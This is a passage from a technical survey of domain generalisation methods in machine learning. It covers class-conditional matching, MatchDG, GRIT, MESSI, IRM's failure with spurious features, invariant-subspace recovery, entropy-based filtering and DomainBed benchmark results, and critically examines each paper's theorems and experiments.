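For instance, suppose each class has two equally common variants, numbered 1 and 2, and there are two domains, also numbered 1 and 2. Let Z record the class and whether the variant's number matches the domain's. In both domains, the numbers match for half of each class, so Z is conditionally invariant, yet Z and the variant together identify the domain. This Z is harmless because a classifier can ignore its second part, but the example shows that the result needs a further assumption to exclude such cancellations.

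### The slab experiment

For an empirical test, Mahajan and colleagues gave a small network two features. The first was simple but unreliable: positive values meant class 1 and negative values class 0, except that some examples had an uninformative value near zero. This happened to no examples in the first source, 10% in the second and all of them in the target. The second feature ranged over seven intervals, or slabs, that alternated between the classes. It agreed with the label 90% of the time in every domain. The mean accuracies over ten runs, in per cent, were:

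| Method | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.0 | 57.6 |
| Marginal matching, adversarial (DANN) | 94.8 | 53.0 |
| Marginal matching, MMD | 95.9 | 62.9 |
| Class-conditional matching, adversarial (C-DANN) | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| Class-conditional matching, MMD | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Class-conditional matching, CORAL | 96.0 | 64.7 |
| Matching examples from the same slab | 97.8 | 77.8 |

Within each class, the slab feature has the same distribution in every domain, so this is not a case of useful features varying. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the simple feature first and then keeps it because a slight shift makes that feature satisfy the matching constraint.

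Exact matching would rule out any informative representation of the simple feature alone. Values near zero occur in the second source but not the first. The encoder must give these values the same distribution of Z as the positive values to match class 1 across the sources, and the same distribution as the negative values to match class 0. Positive and negative values then have the same distribution of Z, so Z cannot distinguish the classes.

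More likely, the penalties were too weak. Mahajan and colleagues chose the penalty weights by performance on the source domains, where the simple feature works well, and this selected the smallest weight tried for all three class-conditional methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a tuning problem than of a flaw in the matching condition.

The last method in the table also had an advantage, since it was given information about which examples came from the same slab. But its accuracy in the first source was 99.9%, and the slab feature alone allows only 90%, so it still used the simple feature.

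### Matching pairs that show the same object

The same-slab method is a case of what Mahajan and colleagues call perfect matching. They model each input as a view of an underlying object, such as one person photographed in several places. The object determines the useful features, the domain affects the remaining ones, and the mix of objects within a class can differ between domains. In this model, the useful features generally violate conditional invariance, but they stay the same when one object appears in two domains. The training objective is therefore

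Σₛ Rₛ(h∘g) + λ Σ dist(g(x), g(x′))

where the second sum runs over pairs x and x′ that show the same object in different domains. In the hospital example, one would pair carriers at A with carriers at B. Z = S then has no penalty, even though the hospitals have different shares of carriers. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's variance penalty uses the same idea, but it doesn't need to know the domains.

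Mahajan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a classifier trained this way is optimal if the domain's effect on an object is partly random. Otherwise the network can learn a separate correction for each domain. For example, if one source contains upright digits and another contains the same digits rotated by a fixed angle, the network could learn to rotate the second set back. All pairs would match, but the network would fail on digits rotated by a new angle.

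Most data sets do not record which images show the same object. For these, Mahajan and colleagues propose MatchDG, which searches for suitable pairs in two phases. It first pairs each example with a random example of the same class from another domain. It then trains an encoder with a contrastive loss, which makes paired examples more similar to each other than to examples of other classes:

−log [exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) / (exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(x, x″)/τ))]

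The sum runs over examples x″ of other classes in the minibatch, sim is the cosine similarity of the features, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Every few passes through the data, MatchDG replaces the pairs with the nearest examples of the same class in the new feature space. In the second phase, it trains a fresh network on the objective above, using the final pairs. The search assumes that useful features are more similar between two examples of the same class than between two of different classes. The example with x₁ and x₂ violates this assumption, though Mahajan and colleagues give a variant that satisfies it.

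They tested MatchDG on rotated MNIST digits, with images at 0° and 90° as the target. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Source angles | ERM | Random pairs within a class | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |

With five source angles, 29% of MatchDG's pairs came from the same original image, compared with 16% of pairs chosen using ERM's features. Better pairs clearly help. But the source domains contain rotated copies of the same images, and the target contains other MNIST images, so the mix of shapes within a class should differ only by chance. This means that neither this test nor the slab experiment creates the shift that motivates the method. The evidence that matching objects helps under such a shift comes from the theory and the constructed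 example.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On PACS with a ResNet-18 network, MatchDG averaged 83.2% and ERM averaged 81.7%. On pneumonia detection from chest X-rays, with an artificial shortcut added to the source data, MatchDG was 3 points better than ERM for one target collection, 2 points worse for another and about equal for the third. On the rotated digits in DomainBed, a standard test suite for domain generalisation that uses far more images, it scored slightly below ERM, at 97.6% to ERM's 98.0%.

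Real pairs are also imperfect. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where pairs are few and the two images in a pair also differ in useful features. Penalising every difference then suppresses those features along with the unstable ones. GRIT instead computes the feature difference for each pair, finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and removes only those directions before training a classifier. It assumes that P(Y | stable features) is fixed but lets the distribution of the stable features change between domains. The target risk can still rise if hard cases become more common, and GRIT's bound has a separate term for this.

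Bai and colleagues tested GRIT with 256 pairs that showed the same digit in both colours of Colored MNIST. Using fixed features from a pre-trained network, ERM reached 17.0% accuracy, a penalty on differences in predictions reached 57.2%, and GRIT reached 67.9%. They chose settings using held-out colour environments, which helps all the methods but requires knowing which feature is suspect.

The pairs also have to cover every unstable feature. In car pictures where the background and a nearby object were both shortcuts, GRIT's accuracy on the worst group was 56.7% when all 256 pairs varied the background, 43.8% when they all varied the object, and 71.9% when half varied the background and half the object.

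### What each added domain can cost

More source domains help to expose shortcuts, but they also give useful features more chances to violate the matching condition. Nguyen and colleagues formalise this with the objective

I(Z; Y) − λ Σ I(Z; E | Y, E ∈ {i, j})

where the sum runs over all pairs of source domains i and j. An added domain brings new pairs, and their terms are never negative, so the objective cannot rise for any encoder. Its best possible value can't rise either. If the best encoder satisfies conditional invariance exactly, the penalty terms are zero and this value is simply I(Z; Y), the information that the features contain about the label. Adding domains can therefore only lower this information or leave it unchanged.

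Exact matching can remove a useful feature with only a few domains. If the feature has k possible values, then with C classes and m domains, matching imposes up to C(m − 1) independent linear conditions on how Z can depend on it, and k − 1 of them are enough to make Z independent of it. The gene variant has k = 2, so one condition is enough. For a feature with ten values and two classes, six domains can provide the nine conditions needed if the shifts between them are unrelated. If the feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain, matching doesn't remove it, however many domains there are.

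The theorem holds only if I(Z; Y) is measured on the same mix of examples throughout. Otherwise, adding a domain with more balanced classes could raise I(Z; Y) even if the encoder is unchanged. More importantly, the theorem concerns information about source labels, and losing some of that information may be desirable. For example, adding domains with different colour patterns to Colored MNIST would reduce the information that colour provides about the label, which is the purpose of matching.

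Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the loss with an example in which a feature X₁ equals the label in domains 1 and 2 and is noise in domains 3 and 4, while a feature X₂ does the reverse. They argue that a single conditionally invariant representation must suppress at least one of them. But both features change their relation to the label between domains, so they are spurious in the sense used here.

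The argument also leaves out the sum X₁ + X₂. Within each class, this sum is always the label plus noise, so it satisfies conditional invariance across all four domains if the noise has the same distribution in each. If the label and the noise are each −1 or 1 in equal proportions, the sum reveals the label whenever the two features agree. When they disagree, a classifier that doesn't know the domain can do no better than guess, so in this example exact matching loses nothing that a shared classifier could have used.

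Useful features can still be lost, as the gene variant shows. *DivIL* (2025) uses the term over-invariance for cases where strong invariance penalties discard them. Restricting a model to stable features can also make its predictions worse, even when it finds them all. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the best predictor that uses only stable inputs has the same risk in every domain, so it cannot do better in a domain where other inputs would help.

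### Matching only some of the domains

Nguyen and colleagues designed MESSI to preserve features that only some domains share. It is a mixture of experts, a network with several sub-networks (here six) and a router that decides how much each contributes to the prediction for a given image. MESSI matches class-conditional distributions separately for each expert. For class c and domains i and j, the penalty has the weight

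σ(4ρᵢ) · σ(4ρⱼ)

where ρᵢ is the average share of the router's weight that the expert receives for images of class c in domain i. Further penalties encourage the router to choose one expert per image, use all the experts and keep their features different.

If σ is the logistic function, the selection is only partial. The weight runs from 0.25, when the expert receives nothing from either domain, to 0.96, when it receives everything from both, so every expert still has to match every pair of domains to some extent.

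On four DomainBed data sets, MESSI averaged 66.2%, compared with 64.2% for GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts, and 61.9% for ERM with a similar network. These results used optimal transport. An otherwise similar version with MMD averaged 64.3%, practically the same as GMoE, so selective matching does not explain the improvement by itself. Nguyen and colleagues examined its contribution by changing which domains the experts match on PACS:

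| Matching | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% ± 0.3 |
| All pairs of domains | 87.1% ± 0.2 |
| Random selection | 87.0% ± 0.1 |
| Selected by the router, without the penalties for focused and balanced routing | 89.0% ± 0.2 |
| Selected by the router, full method | 90.9% ± 0.7 |

MESSI's other penalties may explain why matching all pairs scores 2 points lower than no matching. The version that matches all pairs includes those penalties, while the version without matching appears to be a plain mixture of experts. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the matching term from the full method, accuracy fell to 86.9%, and matching all pairs does no worse than that. Selective matching scores 4 points above that figure and almost 2 points above the plain mixture, but without the two routing penalties it does no better than the plain mixture.

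Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of source domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Each domain had its own rotation of MNIST digits and its own relation between colour and label, and colour was uninformative in the target. They compared MESSI with CORAL at several penalty weights. These are the results for the smallest and largest weights:

| Source domains | CORAL, weight 1 | CORAL, weight 500 | MESSI |
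|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

A quarter of the labels are wrong, so 75% is about the best possible accuracy, and MESSI reaches it with nine domains. The later decline is offered as evidence that matching too many domains is harmful. However, CORAL here matches marginal distributions, so the comparison does not test class-conditional matching. Apart from chance variation, the mix of digits is the same in every domain, so a representation of digit shape that ignores rotation could satisfy conditional invariance however many domains are added. The decline may instead occur because each domain has fewer examples, which makes the estimated covariances noisier. Both methods still did much better with 17 domains than with three.

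The most direct evidence on overly strong class-conditional matching comes from varying the penalty weight on one split of PACS. Nguyen and colleagues measured the remaining difference between domains within each class and trained a separate classifier, or probe, to predict the domain from the features of each class:

| Penalty weight | Remaining difference | Probe accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
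| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At a weight of 10, both probe accuracy and target accuracy are close to chance, which is 33% for three sources and 14% for seven classes. The penalty has removed nearly everything, so this looks more like the collapse to a constant representation than a selective loss of features that vary within a class. The fall to 84.1% at a weight of 1 could reflect such a selective loss, but the measurements do not show which features disappeared.

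The smallest penalty halves the measured difference but barely changes the probe's accuracy. This would happen if the encoder mainly shrank or compressed its features instead of removing information about the domain. At the best weight, 0.01, the probe still identifies the domain almost 90% of the time, so the model that generalised best was far from conditionally invariant.

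## When a misleading feature is stable across the source domains

Class-conditional matching can also fail by keeping a spurious feature. This happens when the feature's distribution within each class is the same in every source domain but different in the target, as with redness in Colored MNIST plus.

### Two hospitals and two spurious features

Suppose that the brightness and contrast of a scan have nothing to do with the disease, but that each hospital treats the scans of sick patients differently. Within each class, both features are Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of each other. Sick patients have the following means, and healthy patients have the opposite ones:

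| | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each feature violates conditional invariance, but their sum satisfies it. At both A and B, the sum has mean 1 for sick patients, mean −1 for healthy ones, and variance 2. Predicting the disease from the sign of the sum is right 76% of the time at A and B, but only 8% of the time in the target. If the class proportions are the same at A and B, the sum also satisfies marginal and predictive invariance there, so adding an IRM penalty does not help.

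The failure can occur even when a useful feature is available. Suppose the scan also yields a lesion score with variance 1 and a mean of 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones at all three hospitals. With balanced classes, a classifier using only this score is right 69% of the time at each hospital. The best linear classifier that satisfies the matching constraint gives equal weights to the lesion score and the sum. It is right 81% of the time at A and B but 19% of the time in the target. Linear ERM on equal amounts of data from A and B finds the same classifier, because the symmetry between the hospitals makes it weight brightness and contrast equally. The matching penalty is zero for this classifier, so adding the penalty at any weight does not change the result.

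With d spurious features and m source domains, let μₛ be the vector of the spurious features' means for class 1 in domain s. A weighted sum with weights b has the same class means in every source if

b·μ₁ = b·μ₂ = … = b·μₘ = c

for some number c. These are m equations in d unknowns. If m ≤ d and the mean vectors are linearly independent, there is a solution for every c, including values that make the sum informative. If the spurious features are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix in every source, the whole distribution of the sum matches too.

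Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, call such features pseudo-invariant. They expect these features to be common in image benchmarks, which have many spurious dimensions and often fewer than five training domains. Their numerical example is less convincing than their general argument, because its combined feature keeps the same regression coefficient at every noise level, not just the two used in training.

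A third hospital helps only if its means have a different sum. Means of 0.5 and 0.5 would again sum to 1, while means of −1 and −1 would sum to −2 and show that the sum is unstable. In general, d + 1 domains are enough if their mean vectors are affinely independent, meaning that the d differences between the first vector and the others are linearly independent. Only b = 0 then satisfies the equations.

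### The threshold for IRM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, proves that IRM has the same threshold in a similar model. The label Y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given Y, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean Yμ_c and variance σ_c², and the spurious features are Gaussian with mean Yμₛ and variance σₛ², where μₛ and σₛ² depend on the domain s. The network receives an injective function f of all these features, so it could in principle recover them. It has unlimited data from each source. The ideal predictor uses all the invariant features and none of the spurious ones.

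For linear f and a linear encoder, the result depends on the number of source domains:

- If m > d, then under mild conditions on the means and variances, any non-zero predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. The ideal predictor has the lowest risk among these.
- If m ≤ d and the mean vectors are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk in the sources than the ideal predictor. An exact solution of IRM therefore relies on spurious features.

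The proof of the second result uses a weighted sum whose class mean b·μₛ is proportional to the variance σₛ², so the log-odds of class 1 given the sum are the same function in every source, even if the sum's mean and variance differ between sources. Class-conditional matching would penalise the sum when they differ, but when the variances are equal, the sum satisfies both conditions, as in the hospital example.

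The spurious features alone can even predict the class better than the invariant ones. Let b be a unit vector for which c = b·μₛ/σₛ² is the same in every source. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, if the classes are not too unbalanced, a predictor using only spurious features makes fewer errors than the ideal predictor in every source where σₛc > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In the hospital example, the two sides of this inequality are 0.71 and 0.5, which correspond to the accuracies of 76% and 69%.

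### An encoder that changes its behaviour outside the training data

Adding more domains does not solve the problem if the encoder can be any function. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that surrounds each training mean with a ball in the space of spurious features. The encoder outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the classifier uses the same weights as ERM.

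If σₛ = 1 and the radius is √(εd) for some ε > 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

For d = 100 and ε = 2, this share is about 4 in a million. The IRM gradient penalty shrinks with the square of the share, so it is practically zero. In a target far from all the sources, nearly every example lies outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. Its error rate there is close to 97.5% or higher if the spurious features are similar enough across the sources and their relation to the label reverses strongly enough in the target.

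The same construction also defeats class-conditional matching, a case the paper does not analyse. Within each class, the total variation distance between the distributions of Z in any two sources is at most the share of examples outside the balls. Most training sets would contain no example outside the balls, so a penalty computed from the training data could not reveal the problem.

The theorem requires a large shift, though. With three sources, d = 100 and ε = 2, the target mean must be about 34 standard deviations from every training mean for the predictor to match ERM on 97% of the target. That is a typical shift of 3.4 standard deviations per feature. The theorem also shows only that such an encoder exists, not that gradient descent would find one, although nothing in the training objective rules that out.

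### Recovering the subspace of invariant features

If the input is a linear mixture of the features, one can locate the spurious directions directly. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduced two algorithms for this, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to more classes and to regression.

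ISR-Mean computes the average input of class 1 in each source. The invariant features contribute equally to all these averages, so any difference between them comes from spurious features. ISR-Mean uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages differ, projects the data onto the directions perpendicular to these, and trains an ordinary linear classifier on the result. With unlimited data, it recovers the ideal predictor if there are at least d + 1 sources with affinely independent means. IRM needs the same number of sources and an additional condition on the variances. Its objective is also not convex, so training may stop at a poor solution.

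In the hospital example, the two averages differ only along the direction brightness minus contrast. ISR-Mean discards that direction and keeps their sum, so it fails just as matching does.

Additional classes can replace some domains. With C classes and m domains, each class provides up to m − 1 differences, so about d/C + 1 domains can be enough. For example, 30 spurious features and ten classes require four domains instead of 31 if all the differences point in new directions. In the two-class model above, the class means are exact opposites, so the second class adds no information.

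ISR-Cov instead subtracts the covariance matrix of class 1 in one domain from that in another. The invariant features cancel, so the method keeps the directions with zero eigenvalues in the difference. Two domains are enough if their spurious variances differ, whatever their means. In the hospital example, the variances are equal, so the difference is zero everywhere and ISR-Cov cannot separate the features. With limited data, variances that differ only slightly cause a similar problem. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues reduce it by averaging the subspaces found from several pairs of domains.

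ISR-Cov can detect mismatches that a matching penalty would miss. Suppose brightness and contrast have variances of 2 and 1 at hospital A, and of 1 and 2 at hospital B. Their sum has variance 3 at both hospitals, so it satisfies conditional invariance. But the difference between the covariance matrices has nonzero eigenvalues, 1 and −1, for the spurious features, so ISR-Cov discards both. ISR-Cov can detect this mismatch because it compares the full input, including the parts that Z leaves out, while a matching penalty depends only on the distribution of Z.

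Real images are not linear mixtures of a few features, so Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues applied the algorithms to the hidden features of trained networks. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups in several image, text and tabular data sets, but the proofs do not cover that use.

### Why iterative matching needs fewer domains

The iterative algorithm of Chen and colleagues described earlier also uses second moments within classes, but it assumes that the covariance matrix of the spurious features in each domain is an arbitrary matrix plus GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent Gaussian noise. Under this assumption, equal covariances, as in the hospital example, have probability zero.

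When two such domains are compared, some combinations of spurious features can still match. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 2 and 1 in one domain and 1 and 2 in the other, their sum has the same variance in both. These combinations can fill at most half of the spurious dimensions, provided the difference between the domains' second-moment matrices has no zero eigenvalue on those dimensions. The next round uses new domains, whose random components are independent of the directions that survived, so at most about half of the remaining spurious dimensions can match again. Eliminating 1,000 spurious features this way takes about ten rounds.

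Matching all the domains at once lacks this independence, because the encoder can choose directions that suit all of them together. Each round needs a constant number of domains, up to logarithmic factors. Even at two per round, 1,000 spurious features would require 20 domains, which is far fewer than 1,001 but more than most benchmarks offer.

ERM and IRM can still fail when the covariances are random. Chen and colleagues prove that when m ≤ d and the means are linearly independent, some combination of spurious features alone still satisfies the IRM constraint. For ERM, they describe cases where any linear classifier that is accurate enough in every source domain is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means reverse. They also mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains under their assumption, but call it extremely brittle.

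The requirements for recovering the ideal predictor in these linear models, with unlimited data from each domain, are:

| Method | Source domains needed | What must differ between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | d + 1 | Spurious means (affinely independent), with a condition on variances |
| ISR-Mean | d + 1 | Spurious means (affinely independent) |
| ISR-Multiclass | About d/C + 1 | Spurious means, in new directions for each class |
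| Iterative matching | Order of log d | Spurious covariances, with a random component |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | Spurious variances |

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on Gaussian data with three invariant and 32 spurious features, 1,000 examples per domain and between 3 and 15 domains. The algorithm had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains, and both it and a class-conditional version of CORAL needed far fewer domains than ERM or IRM. In a second test, they added a row of noise pixels to MNIST images. Within each class, the noise had the same mean in every training domain but a different covariance. Matching the features at several layers worked better than matching only those at the last layer. In both tests, the covariances varied across domains, as second-moment matching requires, so the results show little about data where they don't vary.

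### Filtering by entropy

Some methods use a property other than stability to separate useful features from spurious ones. The information bottleneck principle favours the representation that compresses the input most while keeping the information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) combines this principle with IRM in a method called IB-IRM. Among the accurate predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, IB-IRM chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy. In practice, it adds the variance of the output to the IRMv1 loss, which limits the entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance.

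The bottleneck works when the invariant features contain all the information about the label. Suppose a lesion score determines the diagnosis, and in the source domains brightness equals the lesion score plus independent noise. A classifier that gives brightness a small weight may make no errors in those domains, in which case the IRM constraint does not exclude it. But the noise in brightness raises the entropy of the classifier's output, so the bottleneck removes brightness.

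Ahuja and colleagues prove this for linear classification. They assume that the invariant features are bounded, that the true boundary separates them with a margin, and that the sources cover the values these features take in the target. Without the last condition, several boundaries can fit the sources equally well, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every target.

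When the invariant features leave some uncertainty about the label, the bottleneck does not reduce the number of domains needed. In Ahuja and colleagues' linear regression model, the guarantees for IRM and IB-IRM both require more than twice as many domains as input features.

The bottleneck can also discard the wrong feature. In another of their examples, the label is 1 if exactly one of two useful bits is 1, with some random errors. A single spurious bit matches the label more often than this rule does. The two useful bits have an entropy of 1.39 and the spurious bit has 0.69, so the bottleneck on its own selects the spurious bit. IRM can reject the spurious bit if its error rate varies between the sources, but neither IRM nor the bottleneck rejects it if the rate is constant. A deep encoder could merge the two useful bits into one and remove their disadvantage in entropy, but the spurious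 bit would still predict the label better.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on small linear problems. IB-ERM has the bottleneck but no IRM penalty. The average error rates in per cent were:

| Invariant features | Source domains | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determine the label | 3 | 42 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Determine the label | 6 | 37 | 2 | 46 | 43 |
| Leave uncertainty | 3 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
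| Leave uncertainty | 6 | 33 | 26 | 14 | 19 |

The bottleneck clearly helps in the first row. But IB-IRM, which should work in both settings, fails in the second row, where IB-ERM succeeds. Ahuja and colleagues suggest more careful tuning for such cases. In the last row, the standard deviations are almost 20 points, so the difference between IRM and IB-IRM is little evidence that either method is better.

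Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, penalise the entropy of Z within each class, H(Z|Y), together with IRM. They assume that Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp, where Z_inv is useful, Z_sp is spurious but stable in the sources, and the two are independent given the label. If Z, Z_inv and Z_sp all have variance 1 within each class, then a² + b² = 1 and

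H(Z|Y) ≥ a² H(Z_inv|Y) + b² H(Z_sp|Y)

The penalty removes whichever feature, useful or spurious, has the higher entropy within classes. If this is the spurious feature, the minimum is at b = 0. Gaussian features with equal variance have equal entropy, so the penalty does not select between them. The method therefore has no guarantee in the Gaussian models above.

Colored MNIST reverses the assumption, because colour has lower entropy than shape within a class. In the pooled training data, colour has an entropy of 0.42, while shape has 0.56 even when it is reduced to whether the digit is above 4. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues' method reached 17.5% accuracy there, about the same as ERM. The entropy term may not have caused this failure, because they selected settings by accuracy on the source domains, which favours colour for every method. On a ten-colour version in which the digit determines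 the label, their method reached 85.7%, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM and 61.5% for IRM.

Li, Shen and colleagues penalise the mutual information between X and Z. They give the example of bears whose outline and fur colour both predict the label in every source. They argue that if the outline is sufficient, compression should remove the colour. But colour would also be sufficient in the sources, and it probably takes less information to encode than an outline.

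### Limits on computation and data

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the invariant features, finding them may take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) points out that existing methods for general invariance learning rely on some form of exhaustive search. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under an assumption, some cases have no fast solution.

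The proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a certain prediction problem, even though a moderate amount of data determines the solution. In this problem, the label depends on the input only through one combination of a few unknown coordinates, and the task is to find that combination. The proof then adds a spurious coordinate whose relation to the label differs between domains. Exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a number of examples polynomial in the problem size, but a polynomial-time algorithm that found it to a fixed accuracy from the same number of examples would contradict the assumption. The result holds even with only two domains.

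Zhou and colleagues motivate the assumption by pointing to the difficulty of finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random network, but they do not claim that it follows directly from existing results about that problem. In their construction, the spurious coordinate is easy to detect, and all the difficulty comes from the original prediction problem, which would be just as hard with one domain and no spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because ordinary learning is hard, but it does not show that removing spurious features is hard in itself.

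Their statistical results bear more directly on the number of domains. In a linear Gaussian model with r invariant and d spurious dimensions, m domains and n examples per domain, the spurious features equal a domain-specific vector μₛ times the label, plus noise. Zhou and colleagues show that the domains generally identify the invariant subspace if the matrix

F = Σₛ﹤ₜ (μₛ − μₜ)(μₛ − μₜ)ᵀ

has full rank, which takes at least d + 1 domains. If all the μₛ are equal, no amount of data is enough. With fewer than d + 1 domains, recovery may still be possible if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

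Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of the domains by γ, which reflects the largest difference between domains in the average of any single spurious feature, given the invariant features. In the hospital example, γ is positive because brightness and contrast both shift, but F has eigenvalues of 2 and 0, and the zero corresponds to the sum of the two features. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that some spurious directions can remain almost unchanged even when γ is large.

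If the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least proportional to γ², recovery has a threshold at

n\* = C₀ · rd / (mγ²)

examples per domain, where C₀ depends on the noise and the covariances. With more than 2n\* examples, some estimator has an expected squared error of at most a constant times rd/(nmγ²). With fewer than n\*/2, every estimator has a worst-case error above a fixed constant. Doubling the diversity thus reduces the required data to a quarter. For a fixed, sufficient level of diversity, the best possible error is proportional to rd/(nm), although this result assumes that the problem is already well behaved near the solution.

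On synthetic data with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. These experiments illustrate the role of diversity but do not test the threshold theorem, because the default set-up had four domains and full rank would require 17.

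Zhou and colleagues varied how much the colour patterns differed between the training domains of Colored MNIST. As the difference went from none to large, IRM's accuracy on the worst group rose from 61% to 84%. ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so most of the gain did not depend on an invariance penalty.

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers the case of few examples. The method is structural risk minimisation, which adds λ times the squared norm of the predictor to the training loss. For predictors in a kernel's function space, Zheng's Theorem 7 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

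target risk − training risk ≤ (2σ²κ²/(λmn) + β\*) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2mn)) + 2√2 · M · J

Here σ bounds how fast the loss can change with the prediction, κ bounds the kernel, and M is the largest possible loss. β\* bounds how much the training risk of the most stable predictor changes when another domain replaces one of the sources. J is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target domains, where the distance is the square root of the divergence. Zheng concludes that strong regularisation can guarantee generalisation from small samples.

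The first term relies on an error in the proof, which multiplies the deviation by the number of examples without justification. A counterexample has two domains with one example each, and a predictor whose loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one domain changes the average loss by at most 0.5. The inequality behind the theorem then gives a probability of at most 1.8% that the average loss exceeds its expected value by 0.5. The true probability is 25%, the chance that both losses are 1.

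The last term would remain even with a corrected proof. In the hospital example it is at least 1.5 for a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound does not limit the loss on the target domain. Zheng acknowledges that training cannot reduce this term, because it depends on the unseen domain.

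## Benchmark results, tuning and diagnosis

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method. Each paper used its own baseline, and on PACS those baselines differed by more than the gains from matching. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced the DomainBed test suite and tested 14 methods under the same conditions. The methods included ERM, IRM and C-DANN, the adversarial method that compares domains within each class.

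### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Office-Home (65 classes in four styles) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). In the 2020 version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domain changes how images relate to their labels only in Colored MNIST. The other six datasets are therefore more a test of robustness to new styles and locations than of removing a known shortcut.

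Each domain serves in turn as the target. For each method and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and penalty weight, and trained a network with each. They set aside 20% of every domain to choose among the networks, and repeated the study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 58,000 networks. Except on the MNIST datasets, every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same image augmentation.

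They compared three rules for choosing the settings:

- Source validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without each source domain in turn, takes the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrains on all the sources.
- Target validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on labelled target images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

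With source validation, the average accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DANN (marginal) | C-DANN (within classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 45.8 |
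| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 65.6 |

C-DANN scored a point below ERM and half a point below DANN, so these results are no evidence that comparing domains within classes helps. Most of its loss relative to ERM came from PACS and DomainNet, where DANN also lost accuracy, which suggests that adversarial training itself was part of the problem.

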